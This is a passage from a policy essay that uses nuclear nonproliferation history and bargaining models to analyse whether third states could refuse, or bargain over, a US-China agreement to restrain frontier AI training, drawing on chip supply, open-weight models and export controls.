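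In Verdier's model, each state has a local rival. A state that builds the bomb alone gains *z* in influence over its rival and pays *c* to build it. If only the rival builds it, the state loses *z*. If both build it, they cancel each other out and each has wasted *c*. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a punishment *d* for refusing. Whatever the rival does, the state prefers to join if

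*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose the bomb costs 4, the treaty offers benefits worth 1, and states outside it suffer a punishment of 2. A state whose rivalry makes the bomb worth 6 needs incentives totaling 2 to join, and the treaty's benefits and punishment already total 3. If the rivalry makes the bomb worth 10, the state needs 6, so a superpower has to add 3 through a private reward or threat. If the bomb is worth 30, the state needs 26, which is probably more than anyone will provide. The formula treats rewards and punishments as substitutes, so each extra unit of believable threat reduces the reward needed by one unit.

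Verdier puts Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that would probably have gone without nuclear weapons for less than the treaty offered. Sweden could have built a bomb quickly, but its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Sweden therefore most wanted West Germany to go without the bomb, and the treaty could secure that without any payment to Sweden.

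American and Soviet allies got more than other states did. The United States protected NATO's European members, Japan and South Korea, and the Soviet Union protected most of Eastern Europe. These guarantees were only partly a reward for nuclear restraint, because the superpowers had other reasons to give them. Those other reasons made it easier to decide which superpower should provide each guarantee. Protecting Japan kept it on the American side as well as keeping it from building a bomb, so Washington had a reason to do it even though Moscow also benefited from Japan's restraint. Allies also had little chance to start a bidding war. Japan, for example, could hardly have asked Moscow for a better guarantee without losing the American one.

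The model treats the nuclear powers as a single player whose threats everyone believes, which is a big assumption for the Cold War. Each superpower could have left the other to pay for abstention, or helped a friendly country build a bomb that would mostly worry the other side.

### Why the rivals worked together

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that some states will want nuclear weapons whatever the treaty offers, and that if these states get them, others will follow. In their account, the superpowers therefore have to coerce the unwilling states together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither can take advantage of the other's efforts. They can manage this only if most states join the treaty willingly.

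An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts of the argument depend on each other. Suppose general abstention is worth 15 to each superpower, and coercing one unwilling state costs 4. Coercing five unwilling states costs 20, which neither superpower would pay alone, but if they split the cost, each gains 5. Coercing twenty costs 80, far more than the 30 that abstention is worth to them together, so the scheme fails. A treaty that attracts more willing members saves the superpowers money on coercion, so its modest benefits can be worth offering even to states that would never have built a bomb.

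Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation against nuclear proliferation collusion because the two reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its own clients get nuclear weapons. France and China then became nuclear powers and far more difficult allies, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this experience changed both superpowers' minds. They support the argument with archives and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the nonproliferation regime or broke its rules.

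The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews of this and related work. He thinks the superpowers changed course mainly because the Soviet Union was catching up with the American arsenal, so both were vulnerable and wanted to stabilise Europe. Moscow's main concern was West Germany, and China mattered less. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN as saying that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

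If Nuti is right, the most important exchange was between the superpowers themselves. Washington gave up plans for a NATO fleet with shared nuclear missiles, and West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. This gave Moscow the restraint it wanted most from an American ally. The non-aligned states had little part in the exchange.

Nuti also points out that the superpowers didn't always collude. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow didn't criticise it, because West Germany had by then signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The United States made a similar exception for Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Hal Brands, another reviewer, quotes the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being". In 1981, Washington agreed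 to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. The aid was payment for Pakistan's help against Moscow, which the rivalry had made more valuable to Washington than Pakistan's nuclear restraint.

Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for a few exceptions like these, since it requires only that most states comply. It is less useful for predicting which states will be the exceptions. The Indian and Pakistani cases suggest that a state does best when one superpower urgently needs it for something else. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a third reviewer, asks how the theory fits earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the partial test ban of 1963. Julia Macdonald asks whether a rising China would be as willing as the Soviet Union to collude with the United States. Her question can't be answered from the nuclear record, because China joined the Non-Proliferation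 Treaty only in 1992, when it was much weaker than the United States.

### How suppliers let buyers play them off

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs materials and equipment. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that competition among the countries selling them determined how many states got the bomb. She calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to restrict the sales.

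In her account, Canada, France and Britain wanted to export reactors, and each feared losing customers to the others. A buyer could use one supplier's offer to get a lower price from the next, which left more money for a military programme. It could also ask for weaker inspections or a larger reactor, which would produce more plutonium as well as more electricity. Even a buyer that negotiated with only one supplier benefited, because that supplier knew it had competitors.

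The great powers can stop third states from playing them against each other by forming a cartel whose members refuse to sell the most dangerous technology. Enrichment plants concentrate the type of uranium that bombs need, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country that has reactors but neither kind of plant can't make a bomb. The cartel can therefore let its members keep competing to sell reactors, as long as inspectors can visit the reactors.

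But a cartel needs the great powers to cooperate. If they are bitter rivals, each will suspect the other of using the rules to gain an advantage, and a supplier that breaks them may go unpunished. Gheorghe expects cartels to be weakest when several great powers compete intensely, stronger when there are two on better terms, and strongest when there is only one. She tests this by tracing who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and by counting the states that got nuclear weapons:

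| Period | Great powers | States that got nuclear weapons | States that gave them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 0 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 0 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (North Korea) | 1 (South Africa) |

The counts fit the theory but are weaker evidence than they look. The seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not customers a cartel could have refused. Without them, a new nuclear power appeared about once every six years in the first period and once every eight in the second. Gheorghe also sets aside why states want nuclear weapons, so weaker demand could explain some of the later decline. Her best evidence is in the negotiations, where one can see what a supplier changed and why.

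India negotiated while the suppliers were still competing freely. In July 1955, Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to provide a research reactor near Bombay. The Indians would not tell the Americans whether they had made a deal with the Soviets, but they described the benefits Moscow could provide. India also let Britain know that it was negotiating with France. Britain then supplied the design for India's first research reactor, which was better than the French one and gave India more control.

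Gheorghe finds that India got better technology, better finance and looser conditions from Washington than it would have got from Moscow. Both superpowers had wanted to sell to India, partly to control its nuclear programme, because each feared the other would do too little to prevent an Indian bomb. American firms built India's first nuclear power stations and helped it set up a reprocessing plant. A Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

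### South Korea and Romania after the cartel

The Indian test led the United States and the Soviet Union to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. France and West Germany joined under pressure from both. In January 1976, the members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to insist on strict inspections if they made an exception.

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea became interested in nuclear weapons after President Richard Nixon told Asian allies in 1969 to do more for their own defence. South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and asked Canada for reactors that would suit the plant. The United States first suggested a reprocessing centre shared by several countries, but dropped the idea when South Korea welcomed it as another offer to play against the French one.

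American officials then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it received compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. Washington also threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and gave up its nuclear ambitions by 1981. According to Verdier, the United States also promised South Korea that it would keep its troops there. But in Gheorghe's account, the compensation for the cancelled plant went to France. A state that wants to keep a technology from a third state may find it cheaper to pay the one country willing to supply it than to pay the third state.

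Romania, a member of the Soviet bloc, held out longer. Moscow was slow to offer it power reactors, so it turned to the West. The Soviet Union finally offered one in December 1967, on the condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return it afterwards. Romania refused and invited other bids. Canada put together such a generous package that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1976, Canada signed an agreement for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet one.

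Romania next wanted hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material and can be used to extract plutonium. It negotiated with American and French suppliers, and in 1978 bought the cells from France at a better price and with lighter inspections. The suppliers' group had been operating for three years by then, but its controls could still fail when a member wanted a sale badly enough. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract plutonium in 1985.

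Gheorghe credits the stronger cartel of the 1990s with ending Romania's nuclear programme. The cartel did make the programme harder to continue, and by 1996 more than 80 per cent of the suppliers Romania had been counting on had left the nuclear business. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who had wanted the programme, fell in December 1989, and the new government might have ended it even if suppliers had still been available.

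### India asks both superpowers for a guarantee

India had done well by letting suppliers compete, but protection from nuclear attack was harder to obtain. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Two days later, President Lyndon Johnson promised that states without nuclear weapons would have strong American support against nuclear blackmail. In December, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri said that the nuclear powers should discuss a guarantee for all such states.

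India's ambassador in Washington explained in November 1964 that non-alignment ruled out a firm defence agreement, so India could not adopt the usual solution of an alliance with the United States. A guarantee from both superpowers would avoid this problem, because India would not be joining either side. But both had to agree, since India could not accept a guarantee from only one.

American military leaders supported general assurances to non-nuclear states but did not want to do anything for India that would alienate Pakistan, according to a note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (Foster). They also opposed a joint guarantee with the Soviet Union, according to Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001), which draws on American records.

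In April 1967, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. His own account, *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'* (1967), lists the terms that India gave the State Department on a sheet of paper:

- The guarantee should cover nuclear threats as well as attacks.
- It should be convincing enough to deter an aggressor and reassure the public.
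- It should come from as many nuclear powers as possible, and at least from the United States and the Soviet Union.
- The guarantors should start to act as soon as a threat was developing.
- After an attack, they should act at once and go to the UN Security Council afterwards.
- The merits of the original dispute should make no difference.

Moscow had already sent India a draft declaration, and after India complained, it improved the draft to cover threats and call for immediate action. But the new version said that the nuclear powers on the Security Council "will have to act", whereas India wanted a plain promise that the Soviet Union would act. Unlike the first version, it also mentioned the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department's intelligence chief thought the Soviets had been relatively forthcoming, according to *Soviet Policy on Nonproliferation Moves in Two Directions* (Hughes,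 1967).

Jha used the Soviet draft to try to get more from Washington. He combined it with an older American text and added a promise to "counter and nullify" any nuclear threat. He also gave the Americans both Soviet versions, which they had asked to see. Johnson found the Soviet text very interesting, but the Americans did not try to beat it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to avoid anything that needed Senate approval, and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara suggested separate, parallel declarations. Moscow rejected Jha's combined text without giving specific reasons.

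Jha understood that he was unlikely to get more because neither superpower wanted an open-ended military commitment, and a promise covering every non-nuclear state would have to be weaker than one covering only India. He also thought that if China attacked India with nuclear weapons in the near future, both superpowers would take the strongest possible action, "guarantee or no guarantee". If the superpowers thought so too, they had little reason to offer protection in exchange for India's restraint, since they would probably provide it anyway. India wanted the promise in writing because the superpowers' interests might change.

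### Whether India had named a price

India had spelled out the guarantee it wanted but was vague about what it would give in return. That April, Dawn reported, an Indian official said publicly that India could not sign the treaty without satisfactory assurances. But an internal brief for parliament, *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha* (Haksar, 1967), denied that India had offered its signature "as a price for the guarantee" and added that India would have considerable difficulty signing in any case. A superpower that met India's terms might therefore have received nothing in return.

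Frontline questions whether India was sincere or wanted to show up the great powers, and claims that India never offered a text of its own. Jha's telegram shows that he did offer one, although he called it a personal draft. The draft makes the request look more serious, but it doesn't prove that India would have signed the treaty. Jha told McNamara that besides China there was a second obstacle, the treaty's restrictions on the nuclear technology that gave India confidence and prestige. Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, added that India would be reluctant to give up the option of a bomb if disarmament was not the next step.

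The talks faded over the summer. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to tie any guarantee to the treaty, and Rusk suspected that India opposed the treaty anyway. In September, India's deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, told Rusk that he doubted such assurances would work. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* (2014) puts much of the blame on Washington, arguing that the Johnson administration gave South Asia a low priority and believed India would eventually build a bomb whatever the United States did. If so, the administration had little reason to offer India much in return for restraint.

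In June 1968, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised in identical declarations to seek action through the Security Council, where each permanent member had a veto. The Council passed a resolution endorsing the declarations. Two months earlier, Gandhi had told Canada's representative that these assurances were not credible and that India would gain nothing by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968), from the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi. India abstained on the resolution and stayed out of the treaty.

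A better guarantee might have changed the decision, but India had other serious objections. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), an internal Indian note, lists the public ones: the treaty let existing arsenals grow, had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work and imposed unequal inspections. India also wanted the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, and dismissed an American offer to provide them commercially, calling it "atomic apartheid", according to IDSA's *NPT@50*. Of these demands, India had sought separate offers from Moscow and Washington only on security. The two had already agreed on a common position on the treaty itself.

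### Reactors compared with chips and models

Restraint over AI would be harder to police than nuclear abstention. Reprocessing plants are large, and inspectors can account for nuclear fuel by weight. A big AI data centre is also easy to find, but an inspector needs access to the chips or their records to tell whether it is training a banned model. This becomes harder as the limit on training gets lower, and Scher and colleagues' draft would set a very low limit.

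In Verdier's model, a state that joins and then cheats keeps its reward if nobody notices, but loses it and is punished if inspectors catch it. Suppose building alone is worth 6 after costs. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats, the reward and punishment together must be worth at least 6.7 to make compliance worthwhile. If they catch only 10 per cent, the total must be at least 60. At that detection rate, a cheat would usually keep even a larger reward, so the holders would do better to spend the money on inspections first.

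AI suppliers are easier to control than nuclear suppliers were. By the mid-1970s, at least ten countries were exporting or offering nuclear technology, and the United States had to win over France and Canada to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons program. Today, most advanced AI chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so Washington can deny them to a third state with the help of a few friendly governments. That state has less chance to play suppliers against each other than India had in the 1950s. China could change this by exporting large numbers of good chips. One determined outsider can do a lot of damage to a suppliers' cartel, as Pakistan did by providing North Korea and Iran with enrichment technology that they could not buy from members of the nuclear suppliers' group.

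Models are much easier to copy than reactors. Canada's sale of a reactor to India supplied only India, but every government can download an open-weight model once a company has published it. A cartel of chip exporters would therefore not be enough. The holders would also have to stop their own companies from publishing anything above the limit, because a third state has no reason to accept payment for forgoing a model it can download for free.

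The commercial stakes are also higher for AI. Nuclear weapons earn no income, and a country without them can still sell electricity from its reactors. The superpowers could therefore offer civilian technology while withholding the plants that make bomb material. Frontier AI models, however, are products that companies sell. A state that has one could let other states use it online while keeping its parameters at home, but that would resemble the fuel arrangement that Romania rejected because it gave Moscow too much control. States that could build their own models would probably want a share of the profits or a promise of lasting access before they accepted such an arrangement.

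An AI agreement might partly answer one of India's complaints about the nuclear treaty, which was that the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate about them. Scher and colleagues' draft would stop American and Chinese training runs too. A government may ask for less in return for its promise if the two powers give up the same thing, and it will find the promise easier to defend at home. But the two powers would still start far ahead and control the inspections, so the complaint would not disappear.

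The harder problem is whether the United States and China could cooperate for long enough. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) studied three cases of nuclear cooperation between great powers and found that it lasts longer when neither side worries much about the other's relative material gains, policymakers think long-term, and cheating is hard to hide. Washington and Beijing currently care a great deal about who gains more from AI, and cheating could be fairly easy to hide.

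Even the nuclear cartel has weakened as rivalry has returned. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Russia and China once supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea but now block new ones. Gheorghe thought in 2019 that Saudi Arabia could use the prospect of easier Chinese terms to escape the American demand that it give up enrichment. Third states have good reason to doubt that the United States and China would keep a common policy on AI, which both are trying to sell, if the great powers can't keep one on a weapon they all fear.

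## When a state can refuse restraint altogether

If the United States and China can't keep a common policy on AI, some third states may see no need to bargain over restraint. They could refuse it by staying outside the agreement, and so remain free to build, host or acquire frontier AI.

The simplest way to refuse is not to sign. A government could also sign and then hide chips or training runs, keeping the benefits of membership until inspectors caught it. A state without its own developer could host a frontier project for a holder that had not stopped. Almost any state could rely on open-weight models. Running such a model takes a few chips, while training a new one at the frontier takes tens of thousands, so many more states could refuse by downloading models than by building their own.

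The argument that a state could refuse successfully has four premises:

1. The state can get what it needs from one holder or from open-weight models.
2. That holder would rather supply the state than help enforce restraint.
3. The other holder can't punish the state at a cost it is willing to bear.
4. What the state gets is frontier AI, and not merely useful AI.

A state has to meet all four conditions at once. Punishing France, for example, would hurt the United States too, but France depends on American chips.

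### What a refuser could download

Open-weight models are not far behind the best public ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a closed model had first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind on the day they came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a state that refused restraint would not have to depend entirely on China.

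The real gap is probably wider, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. It also varies by task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model scored about as well in cybersecurity as closed models had six to seven months before. That comparison came before Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a government that wanted AI for its intelligence service would still care more about the cybersecurity gap than about a general index.

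Many developers have already switched to Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. These models handled less than 15 per cent of the use on the online marketplace OpenRouter in September 2025 and more than 54 per cent a year later, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around between models, so the figure is little evidence about the public or governments, but it shows that people who can choose freely often find Chinese models good enough for the price.

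A leading open-weight model is also easy to download, since its files take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a small cluster to run.

A refuser could also train a downloaded model further. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban further training above 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would reach that limit in about ten weeks. This much training could make an old model much better at something specific, such as finding flaws in software, but would not turn it into a frontier model.

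A state can't download a model that hasn't been released yet. If the holders halted, their companies would have to stop publishing better models, and a state that refused restraint would have only the ones it had already saved. To improve on those, it would need its own chips.

### How many chips China could spare

A refuser cut off from Nvidia would probably turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's are also much weaker, so the gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in numbers. Researchers measure it in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power:

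| | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre | about 1.1 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia | 81,000 |
| A cluster that would reach the draft treaty's ban in a week | 1,600 |

The data centre figures come from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which estimates Horinger's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and infers which chips it probably holds. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's total. Huawei's entire chip output this year would not fill Colossus 2.

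Huawei's current output may also be hard to sustain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China makes only in small quantities, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign parts. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

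In mid-September 2026, Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt for its AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Within days it had shelved its global rollout because it could not meet demand in China, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Eric Xu, one of the company's chairmen, said it had no plans to expand abroad for now, though it does supply a few foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

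China could in principle send Nvidia chips abroad instead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would have more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. The Council warns that China could then build data centres around the world with these chips, which are more powerful successors to the H100. But the American licences for H200s require Chinese buyers to use them inside China. Beijing reportedly wanted its companies to reserve Nvidia chips for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Shipments stalled at customs, and the small batches Nvidia later delivered made up less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue.

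So the first premise fails for almost any state that wants to compete at the frontier. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would take more than a tenth of Huawei's yearly output, and Beijing would have to take those chips from Chinese companies that are already short of them.

The answer is different if the treaty sets a low limit. A state could break the draft's ban in a week with 1,600 H100s, or with about 2,100 of Huawei's 910C chips, which have the same processing power on paper. It would need somewhat more of the Huawei chips in practice because their software is less mature, but still only a tiny part of the company's output. China could therefore supply dozens of states with enough chips to violate such a treaty, but too few for any of them to catch up with American developers.

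### Whether a holder would supply a refuser

The second premise depends on whether the supplying holder has joined a restraint agreement. If China had joined, it would be helping another state undermine a limit that its own companies had to obey. If China had stayed out, its developers would still be racing ahead, which would worry the United States much more than a refuser in the Gulf. A third state could therefore find a willing supplier most easily when the agreement had already failed to restrain a holder.

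In an intermediate case, a holder might sign an agreement but still make an exception for a friendly state, as the United States did when it overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme at a time when it needed help in Afghanistan. It might also sign to get the other side to stop, without being very worried about the technology itself.

China might take that view. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool, not to build human-level AI as such. Stan (2026) reports in *'Speed up their pace'* that Xu has argued Chinese companies can't yet see the risks that American ones report and should build faster. Xu sells chips, so he has an interest in saying this. But a government that shared his view would see little harm in supplying a country even further behind.

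China would also gain some commercial benefit. Eric Olander, who edits the China-Global South Project, told CNN that DeepSeek and Moonshot may not earn much from their models abroad, but that Huawei and other companies selling the equipment and services around them could do very well. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States keeps its best models for itself and trusted partners to protect its lead, and China, unable to close the gap, spreads cheap models widely to win allies and revenue.

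China's recent policy is less generous. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. Exporters would be barred from selling 14 of them abroad and would need permission to sell the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibition would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

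The exemptions matter more to a state that might refuse restraint. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, which let a foreign customer's software use a model run by someone else. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

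A ministry abroad could therefore keep downloading open-weight models and rent access to better ones. It might need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model in its own data centre. A state that refused restraint but depended on rented access would have exchanged one power's control for the other's.

Beijing presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision gives Beijing a legal way to refuse future requests, and the ministries could tighten it, but it is not a step towards joint restraint with Washington. Leicht wrote in July 2025 that China was too far behind in chips and models to restrict exports realistically, but fifteen months later Beijing had decided that it had technology worth restricting. He also thought that serious misuse of AI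 could force China to cut back on open releases.

### The cost of punishing a refuser

Withholding chips is the punishment that costs Washington least, since it loses little beyond sales, and it deprives a state that refuses restraint of what it most needs. The United States no longer has a general cap on chip sales to other countries, but exporters still need licences for many destinations. The November 2026 rules on overseas data centres also make it harder for a state to refuse restraint by hosting a Chinese project, and Washington's warning about Huawei's AI chips gives it grounds to punish such a state for buying them as the obvious substitute.

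Chip controls don't affect models that a state has already downloaded or chips that it already owns. Barnett expects that governments might stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. A stockpile would give a state that refused restraint a few years before the chips wore out, which might be enough if the state expected the agreement to collapse.

Other punishments would hurt the United States more. Sanctions on Kazakhstan would put American access to its minerals at risk, and sanctions on the UAE would threaten its promised investment. Breaking with Japan or France over AI would damage alliances the United States needs for other reasons. China would have similar difficulties if it were the holder trying to enforce restraint, since it would be punishing its own customers and suppliers. India's refusal to join the nuclear treaty shows that a large country can stay outside for decades and still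 do business with the powers that wanted it in.

The number of states that refuse also matters. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few states that did not comply. If enough states held enough untracked chips, nobody could be sure the limit was working. States that had stopped their own developers would then have to decide whether to let them resume.

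The present behaviour of the United States and China is a poor guide to how they would act under an agreement. Neither now punishes anyone for wanting frontier AI, because both are selling AI. Leaders worried enough to halt their own companies would probably also be worried enough to enforce the halt elsewhere, as Barnett argues. A government that planned its refusal around their conduct in 2026 could badly underestimate the response.

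### Frontier AI or merely useful AI

Most governments do not need the world's best model. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic most of its rapid growth. Olander thinks a cheap Chinese model may be more useful to a developer in a poorer country than a slightly better one that requires an expensive subscription.

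This weakens the case for refusal, because a state could get these models without refusing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could keep using existing AI and buying chips, so a state gains from refusing only if it gets more than it would as a member.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing AI is worth 10 to a state and frontier AI is worth 16. A member gets 10. A refuser that relies on downloaded models also gets 10, but loses 3 because it can't replace its chips as they wear out. That leaves it with 7, so it would do better to join even without an inducement. A refuser that gets frontier AI gains 6 over a member, and it will stay out unless the punishment is greater than 6. If the holders offer members an inducement worth 2, a punishment of just over 4 is enough.

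The fourth premise could become easier to satisfy under a halt, because the leaders would stop training new models. If Moonshot published a model three months behind the best one and the leaders then stopped, everyone who had downloaded it would stay three months behind for as long as the halt lasted. A state that refused restraint and had a modest cluster and good engineers would have years to close a gap it could never close while the leaders kept training.

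A state that refused restraint would be trying to match the best public model, and the holders of frontier models might have stronger private ones. They could also limit the problem by stopping open-weight releases some time before they stopped training. A state that suspected releases were about to stop would have reason to download every model it could.

### Whether refusal will become easier

Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, asked in August 2026 whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that could prevent them from doing so, including the spread of chips, the failure of restrictions on research, and dependence on AI in everyday life, and rates how reversible each one is. Barnett rates a government's refusal of inspections as reversible because the government can change its mind.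 Chips that have spread to many owners are difficult to find again, and recalling a dangerous model after its release would be almost impossible.

The paper makes two points about the holders' influence over other states. A restraint agreement could plausibly start with the United States and China, each of which would then bring in its allies. If more countries had developers near the frontier, the holders would need more governments to consent, and each could hold out for its own terms. The holders also could no longer count on bringing other countries in as a group if fewer were clearly aligned with either of them. States that hedge between Washington and Beijing are already becoming less clearly aligned, whether or not they ever want frontier AI.

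The technical obstacles are also likely to shrink, according to the paper. Better methods may cut the computation needed for training much faster than threefold a year, since some estimates are as high as sixtyfold. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,600 in just under four years at the threefold rate, or in about one year at the sixtyfold rate. Researchers are also learning to spread a single training run over many small clusters, which inspectors might never have registered.

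The paper gives no probabilities and says nobody knows where the points of no return are. Its list is most useful for showing which developments would make others worse. For instance, the spread of untracked chips becomes more dangerous as training becomes more efficient, because each hidden chip can do more.

Most states that refused restraint would probably still have few chips to build AI with. A few companies control the supply, and new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Even in China, which has spent heavily on self-reliance, developers often train models on American chips, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). A middle-sized country that started later would depend even more on foreign chips.

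Barnett accepts much of this and wants governments to preserve it. The paper recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing online instead of buying chips. These measures would weaken third states' bargaining power even if no treaty followed, because a government that rents all its computing can't stockpile chips or credibly threaten to refuse restraint. Some governments may buy chips sooner if they think such a policy is coming.

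The two positions are compatible if they apply to different limits and dates. Control over chip supply can probably keep nearly every third state away from the frontier for the next few years. It is much less effective at keeping them below a low fixed limit, and it will weaken as training gets cheaper and China makes more chips.

### Refusing for a better offer and refusing as an aim

Some governments would refuse restraint to get a better offer, and others would refuse because they wanted to keep the freedom to build frontier AI and no likely offer would change their minds. The United States and China could have trouble telling the two apart. A government that only wants better terms may still have to order chips and hire engineers to make its refusal convincing, and one that has already decided to stay out may ask for inducements to gain time. India's position on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation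 Treaty was similarly hard to read, because its officials asked for a nuclear guarantee while denying that India would sign in return.

The four premises are also less demanding for a government that is bargaining. It needs the holders to believe that refusal might work, and it can accept their offer before anyone finds out whether it would. A government that means to stay outside needs all four premises to hold for years, through changes of leadership in Beijing, new American export rules and the ageing of its own chips. By this standard, hardly any third state that aimed to reach the frontier could refuse successfully today, though quite a few could make a holder uneasy about a low limit.

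The main reason for a state to make refusal its aim is that restraint could make the present inequality permanent. The United States and China would stop with the best models, the most engineers and most of the chips, and everyone else would stop behind them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only those two countries would start with seats on the governing council, and the halt might last for decades. A government that expects AI to decide which countries are rich and secure could reasonably think that a few years of cheap computing is poor compensation.

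Defenders of an agreement can reply that the holders would have to stop too, and that every country would gain if the halt prevented a disaster. Their strongest reply, on present evidence, is that refusing would not remove the inequality, because a state outside the agreement would still depend on others for chips and new models. But a government might prefer an inequality it could one day overcome to one it had promised to accept.

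More money would do little to satisfy such a government, but the holders might satisfy it with a vote on changes to the limit, a share in any joint laboratory, or an end date for the agreement. The nuclear treaty originally had a form of end date, since its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent in return for new promises on disarmament, which the nuclear powers have largely not kept. A third state that learned from this would ask for an AI agreement that lapses unless its members renew it, so the holders would have to keep their promises to get another term.

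## Competition and coalitions among third states

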